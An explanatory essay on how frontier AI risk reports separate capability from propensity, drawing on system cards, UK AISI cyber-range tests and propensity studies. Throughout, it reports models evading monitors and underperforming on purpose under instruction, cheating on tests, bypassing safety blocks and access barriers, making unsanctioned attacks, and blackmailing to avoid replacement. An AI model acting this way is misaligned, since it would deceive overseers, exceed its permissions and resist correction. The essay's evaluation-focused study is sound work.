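# Separating capability from propensity in published risk assessments of frontier AI models

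## What model risk reports claim, and in what kinds of statement

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, publish reports on the dangers of those systems, as do governments and international scientific panels. These reports make several kinds of claim: that a model can break into a computer network, that it seldom does things nobody asked for, that it did or did not intend to mislead its testers, that a catastrophe is improbable, and that filters will stop most abuse. Each kind needs its own evidence, and a test that settles one may leave the others open. The claims are easy to confuse in everyday English because "could" and "may" can express ability or permission as well as probability.

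### Who writes the documents, and for whom

A system card is the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, reports pre-release results, including tests of help with chemical and biological weapons, of automated AI research, and of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended). Customers, outside researchers, journalists and regulators read these cards. For the general public, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reprints the opening summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra.

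California law now requires developers to publish some of the information found in system cards. Under Senate Bill 53 (2025), which the legal archive AGORA reproduces, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and a system card that contains them satisfies the statute. These developers must also explain how they review the assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Roughly every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

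A risk report goes further than a card and includes an overall judgement, argued from the evidence, of the risk a developer's models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version at Anthropic, with one review from inside the company and one from METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's revised rules. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and the measures that protect them, and it gives a rating for each of four dangers. The rating for sabotage by a model was "very low but not negligible".

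Those rules are set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. In-house specialists draft each report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead. The board and at least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. One of them, METR, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 and had no plan to release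 a stronger internal model.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests of models, sometimes before release, and report to ministers, other agencies and the developer, who can still fix what the testers found. The European Union relies more on developers' own documentation. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code write Model Reports, which must describe how the model is supposed to behave, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A regulator can then compare this description with the model's actual behaviour.

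International assessments cover the whole field. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments, reviews the research on general-purpose AI for policymakers. It influences laws and research budgets, but no single product launch depends on it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) built on the report to set priorities for safety research, with comments from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

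### Six terms and one locksmith

A *capability* is what a person or a model can do under stated conditions when directed or trying to do it. For example, a locksmith with her picks, daylight and ten minutes can open her neighbour's front door. These conditions are part of the claim, which may no longer be true if she doesn't have her picks or the neighbour fits a better lock.

*Propensity* is how often a person or a model does something in a stated kind of situation where it could do otherwise. Most locksmiths, for example, never open a door uninvited, though they have the skill. Evidence of a locksmith's propensity to do so would come from what she does when she passes a locked door with her tools and nobody is around. A demonstration of her skill, however impressive, cannot replace that evidence.

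Now suppose that one night she does open the door. She may have smelled gas, gone to the wrong house, or come to steal the silver. The door is open in all three cases, but her purpose is different in each. *Intent* is the purpose an observer attributes to an action, as distinct from the action and its effect.

The neighbour mostly wants to know about *likelihood*, the probability of a defined event over a defined period or number of uses. An example is the probability that the locksmith enters without permission in the next twelve months, which depends on her skill, her habits and how many evenings she passes by. *Confidence* is how well founded that judgement is, given the quality and amount of evidence behind it. Someone who has lived beside the locksmith for twenty years and someone who moved in a few days ago may both put the chance at one in a thousand, but only the long-time neighbour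 has good grounds for the figure. Intelligence services therefore express likelihood and confidence separately.

*Safeguards* are measures around the person or the model that reduce harm, such as an alarm or a rule that the locksmith must sign her tools out of the shop. They don't change her skill or habits. For a model, the equivalents are filters, monitoring and limits on access.

The locksmith comparison fails at scale, because a developer can run the same model in millions of conversations, and a habit far too rare to notice in one person may then appear every day.

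### What six successes in ten runs establish

The finding "the model completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs", an invented example, would be strong evidence of ability. A single genuine success shows that the model can carry out the attack under the test conditions, and failures matter little to an attacker who can try again. At a success rate of 60 per cent, five independent attempts give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. But the rate is only a rough estimate, because with ten runs a standard 95 per cent interval extends from about 26 to 88 per cent. A different network or a smaller computing budget could also change the result.

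The four failures alone do not show that the model lacked the capability, because a model that refused to attack in all four runs would get the same score as one that tried four times and failed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, mentions a real case in which an AI agent cheated on a test of research skill instead of solving the problem properly, so the run did not show whether it had the skill.

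The "6 of 10" result does not measure how often the model would attack unprompted, because the testers told it to attack. To measure that, they would have to give the model routine maintenance work on a separate test network where breaking in would be a shortcut, and count how often it breaks in. The result also does not show what the model itself aims to do, because the testers supplied the aim. The chance of real harm depends on facts outside the laboratory, such as how many people with bad aims can get access to the model, how closely real networks resemble the simulated one, and how many attempts the safeguards stop.

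The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings about both capability and propensity. The statement that Astra "can find previously unknown security flaws" with the right tools and access is a conditional capability claim. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a relative propensity claim, because the summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rate. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's monitors noticing. This is a capability finding, since the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a propensity finding. OpenAI warns that the error rates from a separate set of deliberately hard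 conversations do not represent ordinary traffic.

### What each kind of claim calls for

A capability finding is a reason to limit who can use the ability, and for what. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance by the developer, at which it must strengthen its safeguards. In Anthropic's policy, one such threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. The planned safeguards are filters on the model's conversations, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. These safeguards do not change what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold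 for cyber capability, and OpenAI's rules then required safeguards even inside the company. Staff encrypted the stored copies of the model and restricted access to them.

A finding about a model's propensity directs attention to how the model is trained and supervised. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry compartmentalise systems, review code, monitor models and gather evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage when they work in sensitive settings with broad access. OpenAI's account of Astra's better conduct starts with training, including the choice of data and how staff graded the model's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

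The decision to deploy needs a likelihood judgement, because it is a decision about harm in the world. Song and colleagues define the aim of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. They add that nobody can judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm without assessing the system's propensity to use it. (With deliberate misuse, the inclinations of the users count as well.)

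Confusing capability and propensity claims leads to the wrong fix. A company that mistakes a capability result for evidence of propensity may retrain a model that never attacked anything without being told to, while leaving it available to customers who would tell it to attack. A company that mistakes a propensity result for evidence about capability may cite the model's good behavior as a reason to make its capabilities available to everyone.

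In practice, the matching is looser than this suggests. Anthropic's policy allows the case against sabotage to rest mainly on the limits of a model's ability while the risk is merely plausible. If a model cannot sabotage its developer, no evidence about its propensity to do so is needed. Once it can, that argument no longer holds, and the case has to rely more on evidence about propensity.

### From "alignment" to "propensity"

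The pair of terms got its lasting form from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper divides tests for extreme risk into "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations". Its list of capabilities includes cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Alignment evaluations would test whether a model seeks power, resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that neither developer nor user gave it. The results were meant to inform decisions about training, deployment, disclosure and security. The paper also proposes a cautious rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. Under that rule, a capability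 finding is enough to call for precautions, and the developer uses evidence of good behaviour to argue for deployment.

The definition of an alignment evaluation already included the word "propensity", since the evaluation was to establish whether a model has the propensity to apply its capabilities harmfully. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines alignment evaluations in the same way. The label later changed from "alignment evaluations" to "propensity evaluations". *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an unfinished working paper from 2024, traces the first term to December 2021 and the second to October 2023, when it appeared in an online essay about company safety policies. In November 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, defined a propensity as the tendency of a system "to express one behavior over another".

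The new label was justified because "alignment" can refer to a system's actions or to its values, and a test of behaviour observes only actions. The working paper states that propensity evaluations concern what a model prioritises in action, not its motivation. Other definitions are less careful. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in July 2023 of testing when a model "would actually try to do some task". Apollo's guide of January 2024 described the tendency as whether the model "wants" to do something, putting "wants" in quotation marks. Song and colleagues describe propensities as "how often and why" systems use certain capabilities against their developers' preferences, but counting behaviours does not establish the intent behind them.

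Whether capability tests and propensity tests differ in principle is debatable. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* concedes that a capability test could be treated as a special case of a propensity test, one that compares success with failure. Testers observe behaviour in both cases, but in practice they do what they can to bring out a success when testing for dangerous capability, whereas in a propensity test they have to leave the model a real choice. Some familiar measures mix the two properties. Truthfulness, as CeSIA points out, takes both knowledge and honesty, so a model that has learned more facts can score higher without being more honest. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a mathematical model that covers both properties, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test material for a wider range of tendencies.

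The EU's Code of Practice lists a model's capabilities and its propensities as separate sources of systemic risk, according to the law firm BCLP. Under the Code, however, companies must define their risk tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate model propensities", in the wording METR quotes. In February 2026, the summary table of Anthropic's *Risk Report* had a row titled "Current usage and capabilities". That row included the company's belief that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals, which is a claim about neither usage nor capability. In Anthropic's April report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the corresponding row was titled "Current usage, capabilities and propensities".

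## Capability: what a model can do under stated conditions

A model may be able to break into a company network when it has a day of computing time and an undefended target, but not when it has an hour and a security team is watching. A complete capability finding therefore includes the task, the tools and starting access the testers supplied, the computing budget, the safeguards in force, the opposition the model faced, and the number of attempts and successes.

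The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stated nearly all of its test conditions when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. The range, "The Last Ones", represents a small company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The testers gave the model network access and told it to attack. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

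AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had gained access to the network. It was not sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Near the end of the same post, in its advice to organisations, AISI left out the small size of the systems and the prior access, and wrote that Mythos Preview "can exploit systems with weak security posture". The shorter statement isn't false, but someone who reads only that line may think the model can get into an office network from outside.

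### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

"At least capable" is a lower bound. A model that has taken over a network once can do so under those conditions, and presumably under easier ones, such as with more computing power or a weaker target. That success does not establish whether it could do so under harder conditions, such as on a network whose staff respond to alarms.

Even this limited inference holds only if the model succeeded without cheating, which testers cannot assume. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

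The model's success rate is much less certain than the fact that it can succeed. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Even if the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this apparent doubling more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

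In April, the first version of Mythos failed on Cooling Tower. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections. Later evidence soon showed that it would have been wrong to conclude from the April result that Mythos could not attack industrial systems.

Failures are weak evidence of inability, partly because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35 per cent of the time. The larger problem is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. If they make little effort, a failure may reflect that more than the model's ability. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's results were still improving as its token use approached the 100-million limit, and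 the institute expected further gains beyond it. AISI later found that raising such limits changes the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress in the field.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by giving it the task again. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI had not tuned its set-up to these models and acknowledged that its results probably understate their maximum ability slightly.

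A developer that wants to use a model's failures as evidence that it *cannot* do something dangerous needs strong elicitation: good tools, a large budget, many attempts, and a version of the model that does not refuse. It also needs grounds for believing that the model was trying. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this of its own accord. But as models become able to fail on purpose without detection, a low score becomes weaker evidence of inability.

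### The Critical threshold

These limits matter most when a company has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, have a threshold called High for cyber capability and above it one called Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many critical systems that are in real use and hardened. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately strengthened it against attack.)

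The definition specifies the type of target and the degree of human help, but it gives no computing budget, price or success rate, and no number for "many". A model that needed a million dollars of computing for each exploit might qualify, and so might one that needed fifty dollars, although far fewer criminals could afford to use the first. Two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model met the definition.

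OpenAI first reported on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter rules, and extended automatic monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and testing.

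### Three readings of "cannot rule out"

A rule-out claim is a statement about whether testing excludes a capability or behaviour. The negative form, "we cannot rule out", can be read in at least three ways.

When a company says it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it could mean one of three things. The most alarming is that testers have seen the model do things close to what the threshold describes and would not be surprised to see it do the rest. The second is that the tests were too easy, too few or too short to show that the capability was absent. In this sense, the company could say the same of a model that nobody had tested. The third is that the company has chosen to treat the model as if it had the capability, because its rules require this unless the model is shown to fall short. Readers learn a good deal about how dangerous the model is from the first meaning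 and almost nothing from the second. The third describes the company's policy, and only indirectly the model.

OpenAI's August post supports all three. The company cited "strong enough performance", which is positive evidence. It called the evaluations preliminary and said that testing continued, so the results were not yet conclusive. Its new security measures were a precaution. Positive evidence seems to have mattered most, since a jump in test results prompted the announcement. But the post included no scores or task descriptions, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold.

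In September, OpenAI referred to its "earlier assessment that Astra might reach a critical level", and Axios wrote that the model "could meet" the threshold. OpenAI's original wording, "cannot rule out", describes the state of the evidence, whereas "might" and "could" sound like estimates of probability, which nobody had published. Experiments on how people interpret such words are discussed later.

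Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, used the phrase differently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The lab sorted models into three zones for each of several risks. Green permits routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. On biological and chemical risks, the lab was "unable to rule out the possibility" that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone. It added that any further claim would need deeper assessment and detailed threat modelling, which traces how an ability could lead to actual harm.

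The second reading fits best here. The lab had test results but had not done the work needed to connect them to a zone. The precautionary reading has less force than in OpenAI's case, because the lab was mostly assessing other developers' models and could not put safeguards on them. A newspaper could still have turned the sentence into "most AI models may pose a biological danger", which would suggest that the lab had discovered something when it was describing unfinished work. The lab's reassuring results should be read with the same care. It reported that no model it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but this finding rests on the models' failures, so it is only as strong as the elicitation behind it.

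### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and this time it described its evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version while using far fewer tokens, and it also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws.

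OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's ExploitBench score as 100 per cent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on an Italian technology site, reports a score of 39.0 per cent on the newer flaws. Some of the drop may reflect memorised answers, and some may occur because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Either way, the lower score is better evidence of what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. The results in *Path to Astra* come from Daybreak Blue, a version with special access for security work, and not from the default product.

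Tests led by human experts produced evidence closer to what the threshold describes. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These successes against real, well-protected software set a high lower bound on Astra's capability. However, the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the post describes only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. The extrapolation is reasonable, because a model that can do this twice can probably do it again elsewhere, but it is still a judgement, and OpenAI was right to write "we now believe".

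The security company Irregular, an outside tester, reported a less dramatic result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate on its simulated network attacks was 100 per cent, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may still be compatible with the Critical definition, even though both of its conditions involve hardened systems, because Irregular may have used tougher targets, less computing or different tools, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". When one tester succeeds and another fails, the success is stronger evidence of what the model can do at its best, while the failure is evidence about how widely the ability extends, and therefore about whether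 "many" is justified.

OpenAI also explained the threshold in plain language. It wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to follow than the definition, but it differs in meaning. The definition says "without human intervention", while the paraphrase would allow a person to help occasionally. The paraphrase also replaces "critical systems" with well-protected ones, omits "all severity levels", and covers only the first of the two conditions. In the 3 September system card, OpenAI repeated the paraphrase with small changes and stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", without "believe". Over four weeks, the company had gone from saying that testing could not exclude this possibility, to saying it believed Astra met the threshold, to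 stating it as fact.

### How a capability became a risk

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* covered the 1 September announcement. Near the top, the article correctly describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity capability threshold. But it later reports that OpenAI determined Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", the first time any model had posed one.

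Replacing "capability" with "risk" changes the claim. A capability belongs to the model under test conditions, which here included special access, whereas risk concerns harm in the world and also depends on the users and the safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI separately judged the capability Critical and the safeguards good enough to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". A reader of the second Axios sentence would conclude that OpenAI was about to release a product it considered a critical risk. OpenAI had not determined that, although the description may prove fair if the safeguards are worse than the company thinks.

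The label "Critical" is easy to misread. When capitalized, it names the level above High, but in front of "risk" it becomes an ordinary adjective meaning grave or urgent.

Journalists dropped the qualifiers, and so did Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, when she gave reporters a plain-language version in a briefing. As Axios quoted it, her sentence begins "Astra can find previously unknown security flaws", without the phrase "with the right tools and access".

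### Zero Energy

In December AISI published its own test of the same family of models on a new range called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger controls and no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

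Most of what is public about the conditions comes from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, an account of AISI's technical report. Beside the April test they look like this:

| Condition | The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Take over a small company network in 32 steps | Gain administrative control of the research part of a company network |
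| Way in | Weaknesses built into the range | None built in on purpose |
| Starting access | Access to the network | Access to the network without login credentials, plus a shortcut left by a faulty router setting |
| Computing | Up to 100 million tokens per run | Median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Successes | 3 of 10 (newer version: 6 of 10) | 12 of 12 |
| Cyber safeguards | Not stated | Off |
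| Opposition | None | Automated protection on the machines, but no people or AI responding to alerts |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can do the task under these conditions. Even a cautious statistical estimate puts its success rate above roughly 73 per cent. Because it never failed, the test does not show the limit of its ability. The two Astra models differ only in efficiency, with GPT-6 Astra needing a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6 Astra's count is slightly incomplete, because "all 11 runs that finished" does not cover any runs that did not finish.

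AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results bear mainly on the second condition in the definition, because the models received only an objective and had to devise their own techniques. The faulty router setting qualifies this evidence, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, and so skip the opening stage of an attack that was meant to run from end to end. Finding and using the error took a different skill from the one the designers had planned to test.

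The other caveats suggest that the results could either overstate or understate the models' capability. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could each have improved the models' results.

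### What the headlines kept

Nearly every news headline on Zero Energy made clear that this was a test. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, also kept the word "hardest", which accurately ranks the test among AISI's own ranges but can easily sound like a comparison with real networks. Zorz kept "hardened". None of the headlines mentioned that the safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network or that the router was faulty.

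The missing safeguards matter most, because they determine whether an ordinary customer could get the same results. AISI states this condition in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. Constantin put "with safeguards off" in the line beneath the headline, which is probably the best a news story can do. The absence of defenders matters next most, since an alert security team would have a good deal of time to notice a 15-hour run.

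Two of the headlines added a number that makes the model look better than it is. "In five hours" refers to a single run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. The headlines could have fit a more representative figure, since the earlier headline about Mythos included "In 6 Of 10 Attempts".

Some of the loss again began with the institutions themselves. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the new tests, and The Next Web took the phrase from his post. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) correctly refers to capability in its title, but extends a result about two models from one company to AI in general. This may be a sensible choice for an agency that wants organisations to improve their defences. The title is advice based on a capability finding, and its readers need to know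 which way the trend is going more than they need details such as router settings.

### Attacks carried out on instruction

In both AISI tests, the model attacked because the testers had told it to. AISI said so in April, writing that it had observed the attacks in evaluations where Mythos Preview "was explicitly directed and given network access to do so". This wording makes clear that the finding is not a report of Mythos attacking networks unprompted.

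A test that orders a model to act could in principle provide some evidence of propensity, because a refusal shows a tendency to refuse. Zero Energy could not provide that evidence because the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models chose their own methods, which is evidence of how they solve problems but not of whether they would attack without being told to.

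A capability is easier to mistake for a propensity when it sounds like misconduct, as with the finding that Astra can sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI wrote that models of this class could do so "under adversarial conditions". Many readers will think this phrase refers to a hostile model or to hackers unless they also read OpenAI's explanation, in brackets, that its staff told the models to do this.

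To get evidence of whether a model is inclined to break rules, testers have to give it the chance without telling it to. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in separate tests. AISI also did this in simulations, and reported in September that Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

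## Propensity: what a model tends to do when it has the choice

Propensity, as defined earlier, is a conditional rate. To state one, a report has to name a behaviour B and a type of situation S, and then give the share of cases of type S in which the model does B. The model must also be able to do B, or a low rate may only reflect incompetence. And it must be able to do something else, or a high rate only shows that it had no alternative. In symbols:

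propensity = P(B | S, the model can do B, the model can do otherwise)

When testers order a model to attack a network, the rate at which it attacks measures how often it obeys users who ask for an attack.

### What a rate loses without its situation

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several situations where a model might overstep its limits. The rates in OpenAI's system card vary enormously:

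| Situation | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| An office task runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise, with an easier target planted outside the task | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
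| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Any harmful side effect, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user first | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replays of ordinary coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

It would be misleading to say "Astra ignores restrictions 19 per cent of the time" or "Astra does not attack systems outside its task", although each statement is based on a test. OpenAI warns that the zero result for the planted target does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary, since the exercise covered only two planted services.

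Even a claim that one model is better behaved than another has to specify S. Astra did better than Sol in every row, but it did worse than previous OpenAI models in the AISI supply-chain simulations mentioned earlier.

A model's propensity depends on its situation, which includes whatever the developer tells it. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant office tests, but in only 7.4 per cent when it had the policy on asking for authorisation first.

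Summaries of propensity tests tend to omit some of the test conditions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 models in fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail when that was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites the result as blackmail "in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down". This mentions the threat of shutdown but not that the testers had ruled out the models' other options, and "up to" gives only the worst case.

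### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can also study how a rate moves when they change a single feature of S. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at AISI with 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and has the chance to suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether anyone would review its actions. They collected 628,653 runs and fitted this equation:

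P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b is a baseline for a given model and workplace, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each c gives the effect of one feature. The equation measures effects in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

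Four features had the largest effects: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's wishes, an explicit instruction to avoid acts people would disapprove of, and instructions on how independently to act. Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything made little difference, but the researchers acknowledge that their cues about this were subtler.

Comparing how often a model does something under different conditions can separate explanations that a single rate cannot. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in some test. It may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the test set-up may be one that could push a model into almost anything. If the testers remove only the threat of shutdown and interference falls sharply, that favours the first explanation.

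The totals are less trustworthy, because researchers usually have to search for bad behaviour before they can count it. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges this criticism of earlier work. The first versions of the workplaces typically produced no unsanctioned acts, so Järviniemi and colleagues reworked them until some appeared. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, to avoid favouring the features they expected to matter. This protects the comparisons between features, but the rates still come from workplaces built to produce misconduct. The researchers say it is unclear how well their findings carry over to more natural settings.

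### A mathematical model

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* separates the model's tendency from the demands of the situation. It starts from the standard capability model in item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for scoring tests:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The test-taker's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance is 50 per cent when θ equals b, and it always increases with ability.

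Propensities often work differently, because a task can punish both too much caution and too little. The paper therefore gives each question a lower limit, bₗ, and an upper limit, bᵤ:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a′(bᵤ − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale, for example from risk-seeking (negative) to risk-averse (positive). The first σ term shrinks when θ falls below the lower limit, and the second shrinks when θ rises above the upper one, so the curve peaks between the limits. Let r be half the distance between them. Setting a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, and setting A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the peak exactly 1. The chance of success at either limit then stays near 50 per cent, as it does at b in the capability model.

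The old capability equation, σ(a(θ − bₗ)), is a special case of the new model. If a system can never have too much of a trait, the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ term and A both go to 1, and a′ goes back to a.

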